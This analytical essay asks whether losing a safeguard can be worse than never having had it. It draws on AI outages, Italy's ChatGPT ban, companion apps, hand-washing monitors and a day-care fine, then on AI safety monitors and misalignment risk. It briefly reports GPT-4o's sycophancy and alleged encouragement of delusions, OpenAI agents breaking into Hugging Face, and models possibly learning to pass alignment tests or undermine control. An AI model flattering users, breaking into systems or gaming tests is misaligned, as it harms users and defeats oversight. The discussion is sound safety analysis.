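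Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes how users of AI services quickly noticed faults at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 and at Microsoft's on 29 October. The cause of the September outages was less clear because no such fault came to light.

### What the outages cost

When ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini stopped working, the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop (*Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini*, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), from the OECD, which tracks AI incidents, classes an earlier Claude outage in July as a limited incident, with errors and lost service but no reported injuries, rights violations or other significant harm.

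These cases look like ordinary losses of a benefit. A programmer who can't use Claude for three hours loses part of a morning, after months of saving time with it. An outage could do far more damage if Claude were controlling a machine or checking an agent's commands. Reports of such harm would also take longer to appear than complaints that a chatbot isn't answering.

Outages seem to have become more noticeable. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted "high-signal disruption days" for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which are days when users reported problems with a service more than ten times as often as on its median day. It counted 6 in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A date on which two services met this threshold counts twice.

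That method makes fast-growing services look worse, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. Ookla took its median over all 471 days of data, but Claude had almost no reports for about the first 195 days, until mid-July 2025. Claude's median is therefore close to the level of its quietest days after July. As Claude gained users, an outage that annoyed the same fraction of them would have produced many more reports and passed the threshold much more easily. Without Claude, the count still at least doubled, from no more than 6 days to 12.

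The opposite happens to a service that was already popular, because its high median makes smaller failures hard to see. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, though it had drawn about 68,000 reports on a single day the previous December. User reports show when many people noticed a problem and complained, but not how long a service was down, what share of its users lost access, or how much the loss harmed them. They also leave out most software that calls an AI model automatically. In March 2026, for example, Claude's website and apps failed while businesses that had built Claude into their own systems were unaffected, according to Carrier Management (2026).

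### Outages as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to how they were about to behave. A ChatGPT outage is an example for stock traders, because it removes the tool at a moment unrelated to the market. If trading falls during every outage but not at the same hour on other days, the loss of ChatGPT is probably the reason. Comparing traders who use ChatGPT with those who don't would reveal little about its effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

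*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used this method on American shares. According to *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong), the study found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent during the outages. Two hours is a bit less than a third of the American trading day, so an average outage reduced that day's trading by about 3 percent.

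The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that traders were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that trade often. Share prices also moved less, and each trade moved them less. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that fewer well-informed people were trading, and they conclude that ChatGPT helps share prices reflect the facts in the long run.

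In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied small private investors in 2,340 companies during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. The paper compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent. Volatility fell by 9 percent and the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares narrowed by 2.5 percent, both of which are good for most investors.

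On this account, the market worked better without ChatGPT. Small investors' mistakes partly cancel out when they differ, but if thousands of investors ask the same chatbot about the same news, they may all make the same mistake at once. In normal periods, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after small investors sold heavily, then recovered within a few days, which is consistent with an overreaction. This pattern weakened during outages.

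Both studies found that prices were less volatile during outages, but they differ on whether the missing trades were informed or foolish. The evidence for overreaction appears after selling but not after buying, and several of the differences between outages and normal periods pass only a lenient statistical test. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took in new information more slowly during ChatGPT outages, which fits Cheng and colleagues' account better. Its model allows for both effects, with AI making markets more efficient at first and less efficient once too many traders rely on it.

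Traders might also have switched to Claude or Gemini, in which case all these studies would underestimate the effect of losing AI altogether. Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic designed their study, *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026), around this problem. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they collected outages at all three providers between March 2023 and November 2025 and separated severe failures at one provider from failures at several. They then examined how shares responded to news when an outage lasted past the close of trading. If traders switch between chatbots, failures at several providers should have the larger effect.

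All these studies compare against days when traders had ChatGPT, so part of the 10 percent fall might be excess harm. A trader whose chatbot has just failed may wait for it to come back, while someone who has never used one reads the company's announcement and trades. But some trading may happen only because of ChatGPT, in which case losing it returns trading to where it would have been without the tool.

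### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. This longer interruption let economists use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in countries where ChatGPT still worked.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 GitHub users. They reported that Ital
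users' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. They also found that Italians turned to tools to bypass internet blocks.

A fall of that size is hard to believe, because ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it. If a fifth of Italian programmers had produced nothing without it, total output would have fallen by only a fifth. For the total to halve, ChatGPT users would have had to account for at least half of all output, even if every one of them stopped work, unless the ban also disrupted people who didn't use ChatGPT.

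Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses daily data on more than 36,000 users and found no systematic overall effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The 50 percent figure, which people still cite, shouldn't be used as evidence of what happens when a country loses an AI service.

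Sardar Bonabi, Sarah Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*, a study of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They estimate that access to ChatGPT raises programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent, knowledge sharing by 9.6 percent and skill acquisition by 8.4 percent. Beginners gained mainly in productivity. But the revised Kreitmeir and Raschky paper, which studies the same ban with data from the same website, finds that beginners did better without ChatGPT. The two teams compared Italy with different countries and measured output differently, and it's not obvious which is right. In both studies, the overall effect was far below 50 percent.

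Bonabi and colleagues describe their results as the benefits of having ChatGPT, but they observed people losing it. Their inference is fair only if losing a tool returns people to the output they would have had if they had never used it. Suppose ChatGPT had raised output by 4 percent, and its sudden removal then pushed output about 2 percent below what it would have been without ChatGPT, while people reorganised their work. The data would look much the same as if ChatGPT had raised output by 6 percent and the ban had only removed that gain.

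Investors seem to have expected Italian companies to suffer. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares of the companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares of the least exposed. But share prices reflect guesses about all of a company's future profits, so investors may have been worried mainly about years of strict Italian regulation and only slightly about the ban's effects in April.

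Italians could also still reach ChatGPT during the ban by disguising their location, and other AI coding tools stayed available. For a country, losing one fairly new product for four weeks may be very different from losing a tool that its offices have relied on for ten years.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Users can wait for most outages and bans to end, but some people lose an AI companion permanently. Companies sell these companions as artificial characters to talk to, and some customers come to regard the character as a friend or partner.

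In February 2023 the company Luka removed erotic role play from its companion app, Replika, soon after Italy's data protection authority had acted against the app. The companions kept their names and appearance, but many users felt that theirs had become someone else. Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further surveys, users of AI companions felt closer to them than to their best human friends, and expected to grieve for them more than for other products. In March Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February, so for many customers the loss was temporary.

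Another companion app, Soulmate, closed permanently in September 2023. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks found that some users took the closure calmly while others mourned as they would for a person. Some tried to rebuild their companion on a rival service.

For a while, these people were quite possibly worse off than if they had never had a companion, because a user could be as lonely as before and also grieving. But the years of company count too, and most people who lose a close friend don't wish that they had never met. Bethanie Maples, Merve Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3 percent said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. If that is true of even a few, the benefit could easily outweigh a great deal of later sadness.

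The harm would be more serious if the companion had replaced human friends. Someone who stopped seeing people because Replika was easier company may have nobody to call when it changes, much as the software firm had no reviewers left, whereas someone who was already isolated hasn't lost any friends by using it. None of these studies followed similar people who never used a companion, which researchers would need to do to tell the two cases apart.

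OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, a model that many users liked for its warmth, from ChatGPT twice. It removed the model without warning in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days after complaints. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

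GPT-4o's users could switch to a newer model, so most of them could still get help, though they lost a familiar manner and some working habits. Losing GPT-4o may even have been good for some people. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. A user whom the model was harming could have grieved its retirement and still been healthier afterwards.

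### Implants that outlive their makers

The clearest cases of lasting harm come from medicine. Fifteen Australians with severe epilepsy received an experimental brain implant from the company NeuroVista around 2010. The implant recorded the brain's electrical activity, and software trained on each patient's recordings estimated the chance of a seizure. A handheld device warned the patient when the chance was high. NeuroVista ran out of money, and the patients had their implants removed.

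One of them, Rita Leggett, trusted the warnings enough to take medicine before a seizure and go out without fear. She resisted the removal and tried to buy the implant. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook (2023) interviewed her for *How I became myself after merging with a computer*. They report that she had felt the device to be part of herself, and describe the loss as lasting.

Some of this is the loss of a benefit, since Leggett already had unpredictable seizures before the trial. But without the implant, Leggett would also have avoided two operations on the skull and the experience of losing what felt like part of the self, and so would probably have been better off at the time of the removal. Whether Leggett was worse off overall depends on how much the good years with the implant were worth, and Leggett's efforts to keep it suggest they were worth a great deal.

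Leaving an unsupported implant in place can be harmful too. The American company Second Sight sold a system that gave some blind people a crude form of sight, using a camera on glasses and an implant in the eye. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris report that more than 350 people had received the system when the company abandoned the technology. If the equipment broke, it was hard to get repaired. One patient's doctors wanted an MRI scan to investigate a possible brain tumour, but the patient couldn't get the company to say whether the scan was safe with the implant.

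Second Sight's product wasn't an AI service, but the problem would be the same if it had been. A patient whose implant has stopped working is as blind as someone who never had one, but may have trouble getting an MRI scan because of the implant. Unlike a lost morning of coding, this is a harm that the product created and that outlasts all its benefits.

### Lost benefits and lasting harm

The September outages and the Italian ban show little sign of harm beyond the loss of a benefit. The services were absent for hours or weeks, most users had other ways to work, and nobody had yet dismantled much to use them. Termination risk should be smallest under these conditions, so the mild results are little evidence of what would happen to a firm that dismissed its reviewers and then lost the service.

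The withdrawal of companion apps probably left some people worse off for a time than if they had never had them, and the withdrawal of implants almost certainly did. In both cases, using the product had changed people's attachments or bodies in ways the company couldn't reverse by switching it off. An office worker who loses a chatbot may be in a similar position if years of use have changed which colleagues are still there and what they know how to do, but an outage of a few hours is too short to show whether that has happened.

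## How do people behave when monitoring or penalties are removed?

When people lose a monitor, they usually still know how to do the job but may stop doing it carefully, whereas people who lose an AI tool may have forgotten how to work without it. The best evidence on this loss of care comes from hospital hand-washing and from a fine for parents at Israeli day-care centres, though neither case involved AI.

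### Hospital staff without their badges

Hospitals expect staff to clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room, but staff often do so less than half the time. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied whether monitoring each person would help. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals wore radio badges made by Proventix. Sensors recorded when a caregiver entered a room and whether anyone used the soap or sanitiser dispenser, and managers could see each person's record. The units started at different times, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the badges from general trends in hand-washing.

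RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that average hand-washing compliance rose from about 40 percent to about 55 percent with RFID badges. Compliance later declined even where the badges stayed in use. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use peaked in month 20 and was back to its first-month level after three years. The researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear at that rate.

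Twelve units at nine hospitals stopped using the badges, typically after a year, when their budgets ran out. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) count nine units in a conference abstract with the same title. Some of the hospitals kept counting dispenser use, so the researchers could measure compliance after the badges were gone. Compliance at the hospitals that stopped was about 46 percent before the badges were introduced and about 44 percent after they were withdrawn.

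The size of this fall is uncertain. A drop from 46 to 44 percent is a relative fall of 4 percent, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that dispenser use in these units fell by 19 percent, from 35 to 28.4 a day. It also gives 28.4 as the average for all the units before monitoring, so one of those figures may be an error.

By the smaller estimate, these hospitals were worse off at that point than if they had never had the badges, but probably not over the whole period. If their compliance had also risen from 46 to 55 percent and stayed there for a year, the later 2-point shortfall would have to last four and a half years to cancel the gain. The 46 percent was measured before the badges were introduced, so it is only a guess at what compliance would have been without them.

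### Below the starting level, or only back to it?

Later studies confirm that gains in hand-washing fade when the efforts to improve it stop, but none shows overall compliance falling below where it started. *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) followed 72 doctors and nurses in a Danish surgical department. Compliance was 58 percent while managers held meetings to present the staff's results, 46 percent after the meetings stopped, and 34 percent during the pandemic. Electronic monitoring continued throughout, so collecting data without discussing it wasn't enough to maintain compliance. But the comparison begins with the meetings already under way, so we can't tell whether 46 percent was above or below the original level.

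In *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues (2022) used live video to observe staff in an Israeli intensive care unit before and after a period in which nurses gave colleagues personal feedback. Hand hygiene compliance was 41.5 percent before the feedback period and 42 percent after it. It was 64.8 percent during the period, but observers standing in the room recorded that figure, and compliance was almost as high among staff they watched without giving feedback.

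The average stayed the same, but some individual rates changed a lot. The feedback had emphasised sterile technique, and washing before sterile procedures rose from 13 to 52 percent, while washing before touching a patient fell from 55 to 33 percent. Staff may have concentrated on what the nurses had talked about and neglected the rest, but the pandemic began during the final phase and could also have affected the results.

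*How a smiley protects health*, a pilot study of emoticons as a prompt to wash hands, reports that compliance also tends to return to its old level after one-off education programmes. The evidence for a fall below the starting level therefore comes mainly from a small number of units in the badge study.

### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, ran an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where some parents regularly arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then began charging parents more than ten minutes late 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. After twelve weeks those centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

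These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week, worked out from the paper's data:

| | Before the fine | Last four weeks of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Unlike the hospital study, this one had a randomly chosen group of centres that never introduced the fine. It gives good evidence that the centres that dropped the fine had more lateness than if they had never fined anyone, at least for the four weeks after the fine ended.

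But the fine never worked as a safeguard. Parents were late more often while it was in force, so cancelling it did not release any lateness it had been suppressing. The experiment shows that the fine changed parents' behaviour, probably by changing what they thought acceptable, and that this change lasted after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't decide between them from their data. The first is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a price, they felt entitled to buy as much extra time as they liked, and they still saw it as a service after the fine ended.

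The second explanation depends on what parents knew about the penalties, not on guilt or generosity. The contract didn't mention what would happen to parents who were often late, so they might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it was cancelled.

### Does the result hold up?

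*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with ten more centres and recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The fine might have been deterring a little lateness all along, while removing a stronger restraint. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness most. This fits slightly better with the explanation that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, since those families had the most to gain from learning it.

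The French city of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when it began fining parents for collecting children late from its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from 159 a month to 96. They extrapolated the earlier figure from the 11 centres with complete records and had no comparison group.

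Unlike the Haifa fine, the French one rose with income and with every quarter of an hour of lateness. The group that designed it wanted an hour's lateness to cost more than a nanny, whereas in Haifa the fine for an hour was less than a babysitter's hourly pay. The French city also spent a year consulting parents and staff, and it told families that lateness disrupted the staff's family lives. It warned that it might exclude the children of persistent latecomers, so parents couldn't assume that the fine was the worst that could happen. The city introduced all these measures together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. The fine also stayed in force, so the French case doesn't show how parents behave after a fine is removed.

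Online survey experiments in 2020 didn't reproduce the Haifa result either. People who imagined being parents at a day-care centre said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and returned to their original answers once it was removed. There was very little sign that the fine had weakened their social motives. But it's easier to say in a survey that you would be on time than to be on time after work, and the two experiments with real parents had consistent results. A small fine can make lateness worse, but there's no good reason to expect penalties in general to backfire.

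### How crowding out would work

Crowding out, in which outside pressure weakens people's own motives, could explain both the hospital result and the Haifa one. Suppose the nurses on a ward clean their hands on 46 of every 100 occasions, purely to protect patients. The hospital then issues badges, and the nurses also want to avoid a bad record. Over the next year, some of them start to see washing as something they do for the badge. The nurses now wash out of concern for patients on only 44 occasions, and out of fear of a bad record on another 11. Because the total has risen to 55, nobody notices that their concern for patients has weakened.

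When the hospital withdraws the badges, those 11 occasions disappear immediately, but the nurses' concern for patients recovers more slowly. The total therefore falls to 44, which is 2 fewer than before the badges were introduced. The badges' apparent gain of 9 occasions came from adding 11 and losing 2. In Haifa, the fine may have been so weak an incentive that it prevented less lateness than it caused, which would explain why lateness rose over its first few weeks.

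Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini supports part of this account. They gave people 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them about three US cents for each correct answer. This group did worse than people who had heard nothing about payment for correct answers. A small reward seems able to displace a better motive, though this experiment didn't test what happens when the reward stops.

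Staats and colleagues expected crowding out at the hospitals but couldn't test for it. They never visited the hospitals and worked from data Proventix had collected, which showed whether somebody used a dispenser but not why. Dai said in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the team didn't have the data to examine the underlying psychology.

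One of their findings counts slightly against crowding out. Units where staff already washed their hands more often gained more from the badges. If those staff had the strongest motives of their own, they had the most to lose from crowding out, so one might expect them to gain less. But crowding out could have built up slowly and been too small to see at first.

### Other explanations for the hospital result

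Staff may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand-washing, a possibility RFID Journal also mentions. If so, their own motivation might have been intact until the badges went, and a hospital could perhaps have prevented the fall in hand-washing by explaining that it had run out of money and would check in some other way. If monitoring had instead crowded out that motivation, the harm would have happened while the badges were still in use, and an explanation at the end would have come too late. Staats and colleagues had no information about managers' policies, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

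The badges may also have replaced older checks. UCLA Health's *New hand-hygiene monitoring program cuts risk of patient infection* describes a badge system that replaced "secret shopper" observers on the wards. If Proventix's customers also stopped using observers, their staff were checked less after the badges were removed than before they were introduced. That could explain the nurses' behavior without any change in their motives. It would be the same problem the software firm had after dismissing its reviewers.

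Or staff may have learned, as the parents in Haifa did, that breaking the rule had few consequences for them. They would have learned this if the badges recorded thousands of missed washes and nobody got into trouble.

Habit explains less of the drop in hand-washing after the badges were removed. *Simple Actions, Complex Habits* (Steiny Wellsjo, 2021) analysed 123 million times hospital workers should have washed their hands, and found that familiar surroundings seem to trigger washing automatically. A badge might become one of those triggers, so the extra washing would stop when the badge was removed. That would explain compliance returning to 46 percent, but not falling below it.

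The 2-point fall might have had nothing to do with the badges. Hospitals that run out of money for badges may also be short of nurses, and tired nurses wash their hands less. In earlier research by the same team, described in UCLA Anderson Review, compliance fell from 43 percent at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35 percent at the end. Steiny Wellsjo found that compliance was 3 points lower when people covered a shift in another department. Both differences are larger than 2 points, so slightly heavier workloads could explain the fall. This explanation matters most for termination risk because, if it is right, those hospitals would have had the same fall without ever using badges.

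### Staff whose work is checked by AI

Employees who have an AI checking their code, emails or medical notes for mistakes are in much the same position as the nurses. If their employer withdraws the AI, they may check their own work less carefully than people who never had it.

The hospital figures suggest that this effect would be fairly small. Suppose the software firm had kept its reviewers, and they resumed checking the agents' actions after the monitor was gone. Before the monitor, they stopped 15 of the 25 damaging actions each month and missed 10. If their diligence fell by 4 percent, they would miss between 10 and 11, and if it fell by 19 percent, about 13. Both are worse than never having had the monitor, but much better than the 25 that get through with no checking. A firm that keeps its reviewers therefore avoids most of the danger, even if they return a bit less motivated.

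AI checks might affect people more than hand-washing badges did, because a badge only records a missed wash, whereas an AI can catch a mistake before it does any harm. Employees who know this have a good reason to be less careful while the AI is in place, and to be careful again if they are told it is gone.

All of this evidence is about people and doesn't show how AI systems behave when monitoring stops. Without a monitor, the software firm's agents might issue more, fewer or the same number of damaging commands, and how nurses and parents behaved doesn't help predict which.

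## Can the loss of an AI safeguard be worse than never having had it?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that measures to make AI safer could leave the world worse off than no measures at all. They accept that safeguards can work for a while, but worry that AI grows much more powerful in the meantime, so that the eventual failure does far more damage than an early one would have. They present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

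### The doomed climber

Suppose you're certain that a rock climber will fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because it won't stop her from falling but will help her get higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

Cappelen and colleagues think that AI may be in the climber's position. Their argument has four premises:

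1. Certain failure: AI safety will fail at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we have safeguards than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

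If all four premises are true, we shouldn't have the safeguards. Only the first requires certainty. The second and third are about averages, so they can still be true even if a climber occasionally survives a long fall.

The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising scalpels, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to bigger aircraft and therefore deadlier crashes, but Cappelen and colleagues think air travel is clearly worth it.

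### The replies they consider

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Making failures rarer isn't enough, since rarer failures tend to come later and do more harm. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that safety gets harder as it approaches perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. Powerful AI could help build better safeguards, but its ability to do harm might still briefly exceed their ability to prevent it, which could be enough for a disaster.

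Others accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that such measures can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. For example, if harm grows with the square of the years before failure, a failure sure to come in year 4 does 16 units of harm, but one equally likely to come in year 2 or year 6 does 20 on average.

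A last group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, look beyond the first failure. Some holists expect a serious failure to teach people more than a mild one. Others think AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe, or that if the catastrophe is coming anyway, we should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their own reasoning about one climb applies to every later climb, that the benefits are very speculative, and that nobody can be sure the catastrophe is coming. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks one severe failure would end dangerous AI development for good.

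### What happens after the first failure?

The second premise seems weakest to me, because a milder first failure doesn't guarantee less harm overall. Suppose AI fails every two years without safeguards and every six years with them, and the harm from a failure doubles each year. The first failure without safeguards comes in year 2 and does 4 units of harm. With safeguards, it comes in year 6 and does 64. But without them, AI also fails in year 6. Over 12 years, the failures do 5,460 units of harm without safeguards and 4,160 with them.

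(Cappelen and colleagues say that holists reject the comparison premise. But holists agree that safeguards delay the first failure, so it must be the getting-worse premise that they reject.)

The safeguards do more harm only if an early failure would have changed what came later. If the failure in year 2 led people to fix the problem permanently, the unprotected world would suffer only 4 units of harm in total. People in the protected world would learn the same lesson in year 6, from a failure that caused 64 units. The argument therefore depends on people learning from small failures, even though this sounds like an objection to it.

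People seem to learn from small failures, but these can happen even with safeguards in place. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI had safeguards at the time. The attack was far less serious than a failure that kills 10,000 people. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said its new safety measures were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that the attack had underscored their urgency.

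A monitor can also record the damaging actions it blocks, which lets developers learn from them before anyone gets hurt. But these records may persuade people less than actual harm would. Governments cut malaria programmes after the disease had become rare, and a log of blocked commands is even easier to ignore than a small number of malaria cases.

### Is failure certain?

If the chance of a failure stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one within a century is about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the period grows. But if the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues would probably say that nobody can keep halving the risk, for the reason illustrated by the darts analogy. They may be right, but the analogy isn't evidence of how hard AI safety is.

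In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the probability of AI ending in disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is also hard to deny. It remains unclear whether people can reduce the risk quickly enough.

A safeguard that might never fail can be worth having even if losing it would be much worse than never having had it. Suppose an unprotected system is certain to kill 10,000 people, while a protected one will kill a million if its safeguards fail and no one if they don't. The safeguards save lives on average if their chance of failing is below 1 percent. That is a demanding standard, and it gets stricter as the harm from a failure grows.

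The damage AI could do may have a limit. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that, if it does, their argument applies only until AI might be strong enough to reach that limit. If AI could already kill everyone, a safeguard that delayed the failure by ten years would give everyone ten more years of life without making the failure any deadlier. However, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that extinction is the limit, because AI could also enslave and torture people.

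### Safeguards that limit AI's power

The comparison premise holds only for safeguards that work like chalk, which helps a climber get higher before falling. Keeping a model off the internet instead limits the damage it can do if it misbehaves, and a legal cap on the size of training runs stops the climb altogether. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because the climber could grab them on the way down. They also mention bans on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies their argument might support.

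AI companies sometimes treat safeguards as a reason to continue developing more capable systems. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as those safeguards kept working.

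This doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped without its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers and heading towards stock market listings, so both had strong reasons to continue. If Anthropic would have trained the same models anyway, its safeguards didn't make those models more powerful, and the third premise is false in this case.

### Giving monitored agents more access

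A firm with a good monitor may give its agents access to systems it would otherwise withhold. Suppose the software firm is willing to lose $10,000 a month to its agents' mistakes. With human reviewers, 10 damaging actions get through each month, so the firm restricts the agents to systems where the average mistake costs $1,000. The monitor lets only 2 through, so the firm can connect the agents to more valuable systems, until the average mistake costs $5,000, and still lose $10,000 a month.

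If the monitor then disappears and nobody checks the agents, 25 damaging actions get through each month and cost the firm $125,000. If it had never had the monitor, it would lose $10,000 a month, so the loss is 12.5 times as large. Rehiring the reviewers would reduce the loss to $50,000 a month, still five times as large as if the firm had never had the monitor, because the agents still have the additional access.

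In this example, the monitor never reduced the firm's losses, because the firm used the whole benefit to get more work from its agents. The firm was better off overall only if that extra work was worth more than the later harm.

Some products, such as Claude Code, combine a monitor with wider access for the AI. It's unclear how much more access firms give AI once they trust a monitor, and the mixed results of the levee studies are a reason not to guess.

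### How much would a developer lose today?

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

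The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on an internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if the models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It describes such misalignment as very unlikely.

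If the risk is low today mainly because models have limited capabilities, losing the safeguards now would add fairly little risk. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that a capable model would try, and that the safeguards would stop half of those attempts. The risk is then 0.05 percent with the safeguards and 0.1 percent without them.

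Suppose a later model has an 80 percent chance of being capable, and nothing else changes. The risk is 4 percent with the safeguards and 8 percent without them. Losing them now adds 4 percentage points of risk, 80 times as much as before, even though the safeguards have not improved.

In both cases the developer only loses a benefit, because a developer that never had the safeguards would face the same 0.1 or 8 percent risk. Losing the safeguards is worse than never having had them if they changed the developer's behavior. A developer that trusted its monitoring might put less effort into training its models to behave well, so that a capable model has a 20 percent chance of attempting a catastrophe. Losing the safeguards would then leave a 16 percent risk, twice the 8 percent faced by a developer that never had them.

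Limited capability is itself a protection. It will disappear without anyone deciding to withdraw it, and may already be disappearing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A developer could therefore come to depend on its safeguards before it realises that its models have become dangerous.

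The chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic is even harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests. Without that probability, nobody can confidently estimate how high the risk would be if a much more powerful model had never had the safeguard.

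### Agents that leave the checking to others

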